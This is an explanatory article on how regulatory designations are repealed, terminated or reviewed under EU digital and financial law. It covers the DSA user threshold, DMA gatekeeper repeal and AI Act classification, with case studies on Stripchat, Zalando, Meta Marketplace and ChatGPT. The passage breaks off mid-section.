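# Revocation and periodic review of regulatory designations in EU digital and financial law

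## What a regulatory designation is and how it can end

A regulatory designation is an official decision that places a named firm, service or product under stricter rules than others in the same business. Designations are common in EU digital and financial law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, listed 28 services as currently designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in its update of 6 November 2026, including Amazon's store, Wikipedia and ChatGPT. The Commission has also designated a few large technology firms under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and national authorities single out the largest banks. The AI Act, the newest of these laws, places extra duties on the most capable AI models. Each law has its own procedures for making and ending a designation, though the procedure for ending one is sometimes short on detail.

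The argument for applying stricter rules to a few subjects is based on scale. A yearly independent audit makes sense for a platform with a hundred million users but would force a hobby forum to close. The summary in the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* describes the concern behind the DMA as private rule-making: a firm that controls an app store, a search engine or an operating system can dictate terms to every business that needs it to reach customers. For banks, the concern is that one failure would bring down others, and for AI models, that a fault or misuse in the most capable ones would spread across the whole market. The stricter rules always depend on some fact about the subject, such as its number of users or its ties to other banks, and these facts change. A designation that outlasts them uses the firm's money and the regulator's attention for little benefit, while ending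 one too early leaves the harm unregulated.

### Designation and classification

Under Article 33 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Very large online platforms and very large online search engines*, the stricter rules for very large online platforms apply to a service only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it. Amazon reported enough users about two months before it was designated. According to *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), it published a user figure above 45 million on 17 February 2023, received the Commission's preliminary findings five days later, and was designated on 25 April.

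The AI Act mostly relies on classification instead, meaning that a model gains a status by meeting a legal test, without a prior decision. A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks, becomes a systemic-risk model once it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to determine, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless the contrary is shown. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the consolidated text, sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model has the status. The Commission can also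 designate a model by decision.

The distinction greatly affects how the status can end. A designation produces a document that the authority can repeal and a court can annul. A classification may not produce one. It ends only if the subject stops meeting the test, and a provider and a regulator can disagree about whether that has happened without any decision to argue over.

| Regime | Subject | Who confers the status | Test | Main consequence |
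|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | An online platform or search engine | European Commission | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Yearly assessment and reduction of systemic risks, with independent audits |
| Digital Markets Act | A firm ("gatekeeper"), with a list of its core platform services | European Commission | Significant impact on the EU market, an important gateway between businesses and consumers, an entrenched position; turnover or market value, together with user numbers, raises a presumption | Fixed duties and bans in how the firm runs the listed services |
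| Rules on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) | A banking group | National authority | A score for size, ties to other institutions, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity | Extra capital, in an amount that depends on the band of scores ("bucket") |
| AI Act | A general-purpose AI model | The law itself, or the Commission by decision | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP; for decisions, the criteria in Annex XIII | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

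### The ways a status can end

The authority may repeal its decision because the facts have changed. Article 4 of the DMA, as quoted in Prighter's *Review of the status of gatekeeper*, allows this when the facts behind the designation have changed substantially. It also allows repeal when the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, even if the facts themselves have not changed.

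When a designation depends on a numerical threshold, the legislator can make its end depend on that threshold too, so that a service loses the status after staying below it for long enough. The DSA calls this termination. The European Commission marks only one service as released in this way, the adult video site Stripchat in May 2025.

Other designations end at a periodic review, when the authority re-examines every designated entity on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has requested it. Global banks are reviewed every year.

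The threshold can also change while the subject of the designation does not. The DSA text on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* page requires the Commission to adjust the threshold of 45 million users when the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. A service just above the threshold could fall below it after such an adjustment, even if its number of users stayed the same.

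Finally, a court may annul the designation, because the authority got the law or the facts wrong when it took the decision.

Lawyers classify these endings by when they take effect. An ending *ex nunc* ("from now") applies only to the future, while an ending *ex tunc* ("from then") applies from the beginning. Repeal normally works ex nunc, so the duties stop but the authority can still pursue earlier breaches. Annulment works ex tunc. The law treats the decision as never having existed, so there is no longer any breach of the duties it imposed, unless the court exceptionally preserves some of its effects. A firm can therefore have good reason to keep litigating after the authority has repealed its designation, as Meta did over its Marketplace service.

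### Withdrawal and repeal in the Court's case law

The treaties did not say when a European institution may undo its own decisions, so the EU's judges had to decide. The first case arose when the Common Assembly, the forerunner of the European Parliament, revoked the appointment of a staff member, Ms Algera. In *Algera and Others v Common Assembly* (1957), the European Court of Justice based its answer on the laws of the member states.

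Administrative decisions are presumed valid. Even an unlawful decision is void from the outset only in exceptional cases. Otherwise it stands until a court annuls it or the institution withdraws it. In principle, an institution cannot unilaterally withdraw a lawful decision that gives a person rights, but it may withdraw an unlawful one within a reasonable time. A flaw in one part of a decision does not justify withdrawing the whole, unless the rest is no longer justified without that part. This last rule is clearly relevant to gatekeeper designations, which cover a list of separate services.

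*Judicial review of revocation decisions in the context of European banking supervision* (Budinská, 2019) reduces the later cases to three factors the Court considers: whether the original decision was lawful, whether it conferred a right or benefit, and whether the authority wants to undo it for the past as well or only for the future.

*Henri de Compte v European Parliament* (1997) shows how far EU law can protect a person who has been granted a benefit. In January 1991 the Parliament recognised that de Compte, a former accounting officer, had an occupational disease, and awarded him about 9.1 million Belgian francs. Less than three months later it revoked the award retroactively. His illness came from the stress of being accused of accounting irregularities, for which he had since been disciplined, and the Parliament now thought it had misread the word "occupational". The lower court upheld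 the revocation, partly because officials had warned him within weeks that the award was in doubt. The European Court of Justice reversed that judgment and annulled the revocation. It held that de Compte acquired a legitimate expectation on the day he received the decision, and that later warnings could not remove it. He had not obtained the award with false information, and no public interest outweighed his own. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether three months was a reasonable time.

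A designation, by contrast, burdens its addressee. A platform that no longer has to commission audits loses nothing it was counting on, so the expectation on which de Compte won his case does not arise. ReNEUAL (2015), a network of scholars of EU administrative law, turned the case law into model rules, which are not binding but summarise it conveniently. Under these rules, an authority may withdraw an unlawful burdensome decision retroactively, and a lawful one only for the future. It may do so on its own initiative or at the firm's request, even after the deadline for going to court has passed. To withdraw a lawful *favourable* decision, it needs a special ground, such as permission in the sector's legislation or the need to prevent serious harm.

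The authority also does not strictly need an exit clause. Budinská quotes a 2002 judgment, in a case brought by the media companies Lagardère and Canal+, which held that a body with the power to adopt a measure in principle also has the power to abrogate it, unless the law expressly gives that power to another body. If an EU law provides for designation but not for ending it, the Commission could probably still repeal the designation.

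Burdens and benefits are not so easily separated, because one firm's burden is often another's benefit. App developers who rely on a gatekeeper's duties, for example, would be worse off if those duties ended. The rules drafted by ReNEUAL therefore require the authority to consider the effect on third parties. A decision to release a firm is also itself a favourable decision, which makes it harder to undo. If the Commission released a platform and then discovered that it had misread the user figures, it would have trouble cancelling the release retroactively after de Compte, unless the platform had supplied false figures. It would more likely have to designate the service again from that day. A regulator that anticipates this has some reason to be slow to release firms.

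### When an authority has to look again

An authority with the power to repeal a decision does not necessarily have to use it. Even where a burdensome decision was unlawful, ReNEUAL's *Single Case Decision-Making* (2014) leaves withdrawal to the authority's discretion, on the ground that a duty to withdraw would make the time limits for legal challenges meaningless. The addressee has two months to bring an action, after which the decision is final.

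As an exception, an EU institution must reconsider a final decision if the request rests on substantial new facts. It must then take a new decision, which the applicant can challenge. The leading statement of this rule, which courts still apply, is in *Compañía Internacional de Pesca y Derivados (Inpesca) SA v Commission* (2001), decided by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. In 1989 Inpesca, a fishing company, asked for EU aid towards building a Spanish tuna boat. The Commission refused twice for lack of funds, and the company sued too late. In 1998 it tried again, arguing that the Commission had since recovered more than the sum in question from other shipowners.

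A fact is *new* if neither side knew or could have known of it at the time of the earlier decision, and *substantial* if it could substantially alter the situation on which the original request rested. Inpesca failed to show a substantial fact, because the budget rules would not have allowed the recovered money to go to a project that the Commission had finally rejected in an earlier year. The company had also relied on recent judgments, but the court held that a judgment can never by itself be a new fact. The test remains in use. In *DR v European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority* (2025), the General Court dismissed a staff member's action over the review of a final decision as inadmissible because there was no substantial new fact.

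A designated firm can use the rule if, for example, it has had a lasting fall in user numbers since the decision, because that change is both new and central to the designation. Reinterpreting figures that were available at the time does not qualify, because those figures are not new. A firm that does qualify is entitled only to a re-examination, and the authority may reach the same result again. The rule is less useful where a status arose by operation of law, because there may be no final decision to reopen. The AI Act's reassessment procedure, in Article 52(5), likewise covers only models that the Commission has designated by decision.

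### Five questions and a thermostat

The general law sets the outer limits. Within them the four regimes differ a great deal, and five questions bring the differences out:

1. Who starts the process: the firm, the authority or the calendar?
2. What does the authority measure, and over what look-back period, meaning the past stretch of time whose data decide the matter?
3. Who bears the burden of proof?
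4. When does the change take effect?
5. What survives it, for example open investigations or liability for earlier breaches?

When the data are too poor to show whether a firm still meets the test for designation, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The firm stays designated if it must prove that it no longer meets the test, but loses its designation if the authority must prove that it still does.

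In regulation, *hysteresis* means making a status harder or slower to leave than to enter, so that small changes do not switch it on and off. The idea comes from engineering. A thermostat with a single set point of 20 degrees would turn the heating on at 19.9 and off at 20.1, over and over. A practical one turns it on at 19 and off at 21, and makes no change in between. A regulation can set a similar gap in the level, with entry at 45 million users and exit at, say, 40 million. It can also set one in time, with quick entry and exit only after a long period below the threshold.

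Some services are close enough to the threshold for hysteresis to matter. On the European Commission's list, the games platform Roblox has 46.6 million monthly users and the adult site XNXX has 45 million, against a threshold of 45 million. Roblox would fall below the threshold if it lost about 3.5 percent of its users, which could happen in a slow summer. Without hysteresis, such a service might hire auditors, dismiss them and need them again within a year. The drawback is that some subjects keep their duties for a while after they stop meeting the test.

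AI models fit this scheme badly. Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on how it compares with the most advanced models, so an unchanged model can fall out of that group within months as competitors release better ones. Its training computation, however, can only increase. A model that crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2024 will still be above that figure in 2034, so a designation that ended only when the computation fell would never end. This makes it hard to write an exit rule for a status that rests on both criteria.

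## How very large platforms lose their status under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has the most mechanical exit rule of the four regimes. Under Article 33, the Commission must end a service's designation once its average monthly users in the EU have stayed below 45 million for a year. Most of the disputes have been about how to count those users.

### From user figures to designation

The DSA counts "active recipients", a wider group than customers or account holders. Under recital 77, this group includes anyone who engages with the service at least once in the period, even just by seeing its content (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A person who scrolls through a marketplace's listings without buying anything therefore counts as much as a daily shopper.

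Article 24(2) requires providers of platforms and search engines to publish, at least once every six months, their average number of users over the past six months. If the figure is 45 million or more, the Commission adopts a designation decision under Article 33, after consulting the member state where the provider has its seat or considering information from that state's regulator. The full text of both articles is in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

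The Commission does not have to accept the provider's figure. It can request more information or use any other data it has, and it can designate a provider that publishes no figure. If it relies on either the requested information or other data, it must give the provider ten working days to comment. The stricter duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision.

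The threshold is set at 10 percent of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent, the Commission resets the threshold to 10 percent of the current population, rounded to the nearest million. From about 450 million people, a 5 percent rise would give a threshold of 47 million and a 5 percent fall one of 43 million. Roblox, with 46.6 million users, would be below the 47 million threshold. Article 33 has no transitional rule for such a change, so it is unclear whether Roblox could count the months before it towards the year below the threshold that it needs to lose its status.

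### A year below the threshold

Under Article 33(5), the Commission must terminate the designation if the service stays below the threshold of 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU for an uninterrupted year. The duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider, the same delay that applies when they begin. Designation uses the same threshold but requires only a single figure at or above it, not a year of them.

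Take an invented video service with these six-monthly averages:

| Period | Average monthly users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January–June, year 1 | 47.0 million | The Commission designates the service |
| July–December, year 1 | 44.1 million | Six months below |
| January–June, year 2 | 45.2 million | Above again, so the count returns to zero |
| July–December, year 2 | 43.5 million | Six months below |
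| January–June, year 3 | 42.8 million | Twelve months below, so the Commission must terminate |

If the Commission notifies the termination on 1 September of year 3, the duties end on 1 January of year 4. If the service had had 44.9 million users in the first half of year 2 instead of 45.2 million, it would have completed its year below the threshold twelve months earlier. Because of a difference of 300,000 users, less than 1 percent of its audience, it must undergo audits and carry out risk assessments for another year.

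Because user numbers are averaged over six months, a single busy month does not necessarily restart the year that a service must spend below the threshold of 45 million. Five months at 42 million and one at 55 million, for example, average 44.2 million.

In the table, the year covers the months in which the provider measured its users. It could also run from the publication of the first low figure, and the service would then have to wait for a third low figure, about six months later. Article 33 does not specify which method applies. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, although under the EU treaties a provider kept waiting too long can call on the Commission to act and then sue for failure to act.

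### Stripchat's release and the investigation that continued

Stripchat, run by the Cypriot company Technius, is the only service so far to lose its status as a very large platform. The Commission designated it on 20 December 2023, along with its competitors Pornhub and XVideos, so its stricter duties began in late April 2024. The Commission added XNXX in July 2024.

In February 2025 the four sites published much lower user figures. *Due to alleged measurement errors* (Bodoky, 2025) reports that XVideos fell from 84 million to 31 million users in a single report and XNXX from 77 million to 46 million, while Pornhub and Stripchat each reported between 20 and 26 million. The sites attributed the drop to better measurement, saying they had previously counted people who only sometimes browse in private mode as several visitors. XVideos said these people made up about 40 percent of its users.

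Three of the four were now below the threshold by their own figures, but the Commission ended only Stripchat's designation. XVideos could hardly have qualified that spring, because its previous report had listed 84 million users. Pornhub remains designated. According to the European Commission's list, the Commission itself determined Pornhub's figure of "above 45" million users.

On 27 May 2025, the European Commission announced in *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (2025) that it was releasing Stripchat from its designation as a very large online platform. Stripchat had requested this, and the Commission's assessment confirmed that the platform had stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The duties attached to the designation ended four months later, in late September, after applying for about 17 months.

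On the same day that it ended Stripchat's designation as a very large platform, the Commission opened formal proceedings against all four sites, including Stripchat, over the protection of children. The proceedings concern the general duty in Article 28 to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, which still applies to Stripchat. They also concern the duties in Articles 34 and 35, which apply only to very large services, to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including risks to children.

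The Commission had based its suspicions partly on the risk assessments and audit reports that the sites sent in June and December 2024, when Stripchat was still designated. Termination applies only from the date it takes effect (ex nunc), so it does not excuse breaches from that period. On 26 March 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings, a provisional statement of its case to which the provider can respond. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found Stripchat in breach of the Digital Services Act* summarises the findings against Stripchat: its risk assessment lacked objective and thorough methods, gave too much weight to business concerns, and misrepresented or ignored its meetings with children's rights groups.

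SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026) reports that the Commission assessed compliance with the general duty against its 2025 guidelines on the protection of minors. These guidelines were still a draft on the day of Stripchat's release. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list showed no final decision in the case. A breach of the DSA can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to CNA's *Stripchat loses legal fight against EU tech label*.

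Under Article 56 of the DSA, the Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to very large services. The member state where the provider has its main establishment enforces the general duties, though the Commission can also enforce them against providers of very large services. Since Stripchat's designation ended, the Cyprus Radiotelevision Authority has supervised it.

The Cypriot authority cannot take over the risk-assessment part of the case, because no national authority has power over those duties. If the Commission had lost its own power when the designation ended, nobody could penalise a breach of them from 2024, and a platform under investigation could escape a penalty by shrinking. The Commission issued findings ten months after the termination, in effect claiming that its power continues. That claim is weaker for the general duty, which Cyprus can enforce and which the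 Commission can enforce only against providers of very large services. Article 56 has no clause for proceedings still open when a designation ends, so the courts may have to decide whether the power continues if the Commission fines Stripchat.

Designated services pay the Commission a yearly fee to cover its supervisory costs. The Commission set one for Stripchat on 26 November 2025, two months after Stripchat's duties as a very large platform had stopped. Technius challenged the fee in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*.

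### The challenge to the original designation

Technius had already sued over the designation itself on 29 February 2024, according to *Technius v Commission* (2024), a notice published by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which includes the General Court. It continued the case after the designation ended. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that at the hearing in November 2025, the company argued that new data showed Stripchat should never have had the status. An annulment would have removed the legal basis for the risk-assessment charges.

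The dispute was about bounce visits, in which someone opens a page and leaves without doing anything. Technius took the analytics firm Similarweb's figure of about 62 million unique visitors and deducted 49 percent for bounces, which gave the 31.8 million it declared. The Commission accepted Similarweb's figure but rejected the deduction. Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* explains that Similarweb's definition of a unique visitor already filters out many bounce visits, so Technius was removing some of them twice. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024), which intervened on the Commission's side, pointed out that Technius had chosen the counting method itself.

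Similarweb later revised its method. Its new estimate for the same months, September 2022 to February 2023, was 37.3 million, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). If that is right, Stripchat was already below the threshold in that period.

The General Court nevertheless dismissed the action on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The legality of a designation depends on the data reported to the Commission up to the day of the decision. Estimates of this kind keep changing with the algorithms that produce them, and nobody could rely on a designation if each revision could undo past decisions. The court also held that the Commission did not have to work out a correct bounce rate for a provider that had not done so itself.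 Technius had suggested Google Trends as a cross-check only after the administrative procedure was over, and Google Trends reflects only searches made on Google. The court considered ten working days enough time to comment because a provider should already have its user data at hand. Technius can appeal on points of law until late December 2026.

A corrected count can therefore help a platform only for the future, through the one-year rule. If the 37.3 million figure is accurate, this is hard on Technius, because Stripchat spent 17 months under duties meant for larger services. But Technius chose both the data source and the deduction, and the Commission could not have known in 2023 what Similarweb would publish a year later.

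The case also shows that outsiders can have a legal interest in a designation. According to ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice*, the court let the organisation intervene because an annulment would have substantially reduced its rights to represent users against the platform. The organisation had also relied on researchers' rights of access to data. Terminating a designation removes the same opportunities from then on, yet Article 33 gives such groups no role in the procedure.

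### What counts as a user

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed which of its users the Commission should count. It sells its own goods and also lets other sellers offer theirs through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform under the DSA, because that is the only part of its business in which it stores information supplied by others. When the Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, it counted all of the site's roughly 83 million users. Zalando replied that only about 30 million were relevant, an estimate based on the partners' share of sales by value.

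On 3 September 2025, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation. According to the CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), designation depends on how many people saw information from other sellers, which sales do not measure. Where Zalando and a partner sold the same item, the site showed a single product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or similar detail. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

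This puts the burden of proof on the provider. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users in retail and 26.8 million for third-party content, and the second figure alone would put it far below the threshold. If Zalando could reliably measure who sees partners' offers, it could therefore lose its status a year later, even without losing any customers. The court left this possibility open, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

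The Commission's list gives LinkedIn, the professional network, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. The two figures cannot be added, since one person can make many visits. If only logged-in users counted, a loss of half a percent would take LinkedIn below the threshold, but recital 77 does not limit the count to registered users. XNXX and Roblox are similarly close to the threshold. In January 2026, the Commission designated the messaging service WhatsApp only for its Channels feature, which broadcasts to large audiences, and left out private messaging (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). The list puts it at 51.7 million users.

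Article 33(3) allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act setting a common method for counting users, but the Commission has not done so. A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, notes that figures from different providers may therefore not be comparable. Zalando and Technius argued that the lack of a common method made the law too uncertain, but both lost on this point. The General Court accepted that providers have some freedom to choose a method, as long as it is reliable.

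The court was stricter when the Commission needed its own method for counting users, whose numbers affect the supervisory fee. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had adopted that method in the wrong legal form (SCL, *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees*, 2025).

### ChatGPT and the models behind it

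On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI assistant to receive the status. The Commission based the designation on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The stricter duties apply from January 2027.

ChatGPT had been far above the user threshold for some time. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million search users by October 2025, but it was unclear whether a service that writes its own answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. A service can therefore stay outside the stricter rules for ten months or more after its user numbers pass the threshold.

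The designation attaches to the service and its users. OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT without affecting its status, because Article 33 does not refer to the technology a service runs on. The duties cover each model for as long as it is part of ChatGPT, and no Commission decision is needed when OpenAI adds or withdraws one. A new model may still require a new risk assessment, since Article 34 requires one before a provider introduces functions likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

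ChatGPT would lose the status only if the number of people using its search function fell by about 72 percent and stayed below the threshold for a year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. On that reading, the duties extend to chat, but only search users count towards the threshold. If people stopped using search but chatted as much as before, the designation would end for both functions.

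### A predictable rule and an unreliable number

A provider can anticipate termination because the threshold, the waiting period and its own figures are public. Once a platform has stayed below the threshold for a year, the Commission must end the designation, whereas the general law on repeal gives it discretion. The Commission cannot extend the designation because it considers the service dangerous, nor can a platform end it early by arguing that the service is harmless. Technius made a similar argument in court, claiming that Stripchat does not pose the systemic risks the DSA is meant to address. ARTICLE 19 answered that designation comes first and that the platform must then assess the risks itself.

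The rule is weak because providers count their own users. A service near the threshold can avoid the cost of audits by finding a method that counts fewer people, and the reports of February 2025 show how much a new method can change the result. XVideos's reported user count fell by 53 million in one reporting period. The Commission can check these counts, and evidently does, but it often has to rely on data that the provider selected. Article 33(5) also does not specify who must prove that a service has stayed below the threshold. If the courts applied the reasoning from *Zalando* to exits, a platform with poor data would remain designated.

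User numbers can also fall because a platform complies. Bodoky suggests that age checks deter many visitors to adult sites, and notes that XVideos had already fallen from 150 million to 84 million users during 2024. A site that introduced effective checks might drop below 45 million users and lose the duty to assess whether those checks work. This may be acceptable, because fewer people would be exposed to the risks and the national regulator would still enforce the general duty to protect minors.

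A common counting method would leave much less room to choose a convenient number. A&L Goodbody expects the *Zalando* ruling to reduce the pressure on the Commission to adopt such a method, because the court has confirmed that designations are valid without one.

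## How gatekeeper designations are repealed and reviewed under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA also counts users, but the Commission can designate a firm that misses the thresholds, and a firm that exceeds all of them can still persuade the Commission not to list one of its services. The Commission has as much discretion over ending a designation. Under Article 4, it may repeal a designation at any time and must review it at least every three years, but the article gives little detail on how. So far the Commission has removed one service from its list, Meta's Facebook Marketplace.

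### Three requirements, each with a number

Article 3 of the DMA, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in September 2022, sets three requirements for designating a firm as a gatekeeper. The firm must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users. Its position must be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so in the near future. The ten kinds of core platform service include search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing.

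The law presumes that a firm meets each requirement once it reaches certain numbers:

| Requirement | Presumed when |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one; and the firm provides the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
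| Entrenched position | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

A business user is anyone who uses the service in a commercial or professional capacity to provide goods or services to end users. Someone who sells forty sofas a month is probably a business user, unlike someone selling an old sofa. An annex to the DMA sets out how to count both groups for each kind of service, so firms have less freedom to choose a method than under the DSA.

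A firm that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. It can argue in the notification that a service exceptionally does not satisfy the requirements because of the circumstances in which it operates. The Commission can reject these arguments at once unless they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

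The firm bears the burden of proof. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court left Meta's chat service Messenger on the list of designated services. It repeated a test from an earlier case about TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that the firm's arguments must show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is in doubt. The arguments must also relate directly to the thresholds, for example to how far a service exceeds them. Meta had argued that Messenger carried at most 5 percent of communications between businesses and consumers, but it had calculated this figure with a method from competition law without explaining why that method was relevant. It also pointed out that 73 percent of users had more than one messaging service, but that figure covered only Germany in 2021.

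Other firms have persuaded the Commission not to designate their services. Apple notified the Commission about its advertising service and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025 and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed on 5 February 2026, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

Article 3(5) allows this rebuttal only at the notification stage. A firm that argues two years later that its service is no longer a gateway has to rely on Article 4.

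### What Article 4 requires of the Commission

Under Article 4(1), the Commission may reconsider, amend or repeal a gatekeeper designation "at any moment", on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed substantially or the decision was based on wrong information. Repeal is therefore discretionary and has no waiting period. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must repeal a designation, but only after the service has been below the user threshold for a year.

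The article also gives no deadline for answering a request. The DMA is otherwise full of time limits, though two of them are only targets:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The firm notifies that it meets the thresholds | 2 months |
| The Commission designates the firm | 45 working days |
| The Commission investigates a serious rebuttal | 5 months (target) |
| The Commission investigates a firm below the thresholds | 12 months (target) |
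| The firm complies after designation | 6 months |
| The Commission reviews a designation | At least every 3 years |
| The Commission answers a request for repeal | None |

A firm that waits too long can fall back on the general remedy for failure to act, which is slow.

In the periodic review under Article 4(2), the Commission must examine whether each gatekeeper still satisfies the three requirements themselves, and whether its list of services needs to change. A firm still far above the user thresholds could therefore lose its designation if its service had stopped being an important gateway, though nobody has yet tested this. Article 4 requires the Commission to adopt a decision confirming, amending or repealing the designation only if it finds that the facts have changed.

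Article 4(2) expressly provides that a pending review does not suspend the gatekeeper's duties. The Act has no equivalent provision for requests under Article 4(1), but these do not suspend the duties either, because a designation stays valid until it is repealed or annulled. A late review also leaves the designation in force, since gatekeeper status has no expiry date.

Designation covers both a firm and a list of its services, so repeal can be partial. Meta remained a gatekeeper after the Commission removed Marketplace from the list, because Facebook and several other services were still on it. ByteDance has only one listed service, TikTok, and the travel company Booking also has only one, so either firm would lose its gatekeeper status if that service were removed.

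### How Meta got Marketplace off the list

Marketplace is the part of Facebook where people advertise things for sale. When Meta notified the Commission of its services on 3 July 2023, it argued that Marketplace was simply a feature of the Facebook social network and had too few business users to qualify on its own. The Commission disagreed, and on 5 September 2023 it listed Marketplace as an online intermediation service, which allows businesses to offer goods or services to consumers.

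It was hard to tell which Marketplace sellers were businesses, because professional sellers could advertise through ordinary personal profiles and Meta did not officially identify them. The Commission therefore adapted Meta's internal measure of a "power seller". It counted anyone in the EU who had created at least 28 listings in at least one month of the year, with at least 80 percent of them in the same category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

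Meta had already begun pushing these sellers out. In January 2023 it stopped businesses in France and Germany from using their Facebook business pages to list vehicles and property. On 31 July, five weeks before the designation, it limited every user to 20 listings a month per category, and to 5 for vehicles, car parts and property. More measures followed in December 2023 and January 2024. *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke* (Hirst, 2025) reports that, according to the Commission's published repeal decision, more than 150,000 EU sellers were removed shortly before Meta's request.

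On 5 March 2024, two days before its gatekeeper duties began to apply, Meta asked the Commission to remove Marketplace from its designation because the service was now only for consumers dealing with each other. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025. It found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and was therefore no longer an important gateway.

Meta's lawyers complained that the Commission's answer had taken about 14 months, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*. That looks slow beside the ten weeks the Commission needed for Apple Maps, where it also had to decide whether a service was an important gateway. But the threshold explains part of the wait. The DMA counts business users over the last financial year, and in March 2024 that year was 2023, when many of the sellers were still on the service. No full year below 10,000 business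 users could exist before the end of December 2024, so nearly ten of the 14 months were unavoidable on the ground the Commission chose.

The Commission could have repealed the designation on another ground. If businesses could no longer sell on Marketplace, it was arguably no longer an intermediation service, and deciding that would not have required a full year of figures. The repeal decision left this question open and did not examine Meta's fallback argument that Marketplace was too small a part of the overall market to be an important gateway. The gatekeeper duties continued to apply in the meantime.

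This way out is somewhat perverse, because the DMA protects businesses that depend on a gatekeeper, and Meta escaped it by getting rid of those businesses. Article 13 forbids a firm to split up a service to stay below the thresholds, but Meta had not done that. The outcome still fits the law's purpose, because a service with hardly any business users is not a gateway for them. The sellers who lost a sales channel may disagree, but Article 4 gives them no say in the decision.

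The Marketplace repeal also shows that the DMA's presumption of an entrenched position is harder to gain than to lose, the opposite of hysteresis. A service must exceed both user thresholds for three financial years before the presumption applies, but a single year below either threshold breaks it. Because Marketplace was below 10,000 business users in 2024, the full presumption cannot return before early 2028, even if it exceeds the threshold in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Under the DSA, by contrast, a single user figure is enough for designation, while release takes a year.

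A gatekeeper might therefore be tempted to let a service miss the thresholds for one year to avoid designation for three. The Commission's discretion is the main safeguard against this. A service that loses the presumption may still meet the underlying requirement, so the Commission could refuse to repeal its designation if the drop looks temporary. The Commission can also designate a service that does not meet the thresholds. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) notes that the Commission could designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recovered.

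### Why the court annulled a designation that had already ended

Meta challenged the designations of Messenger and Marketplace in court in 2023. The Commission revoked Marketplace's designation six weeks before the hearing on 3 June 2025, so the General Court had to check whether Meta still had anything to gain from the case, even though the Commission did not dispute that it did.

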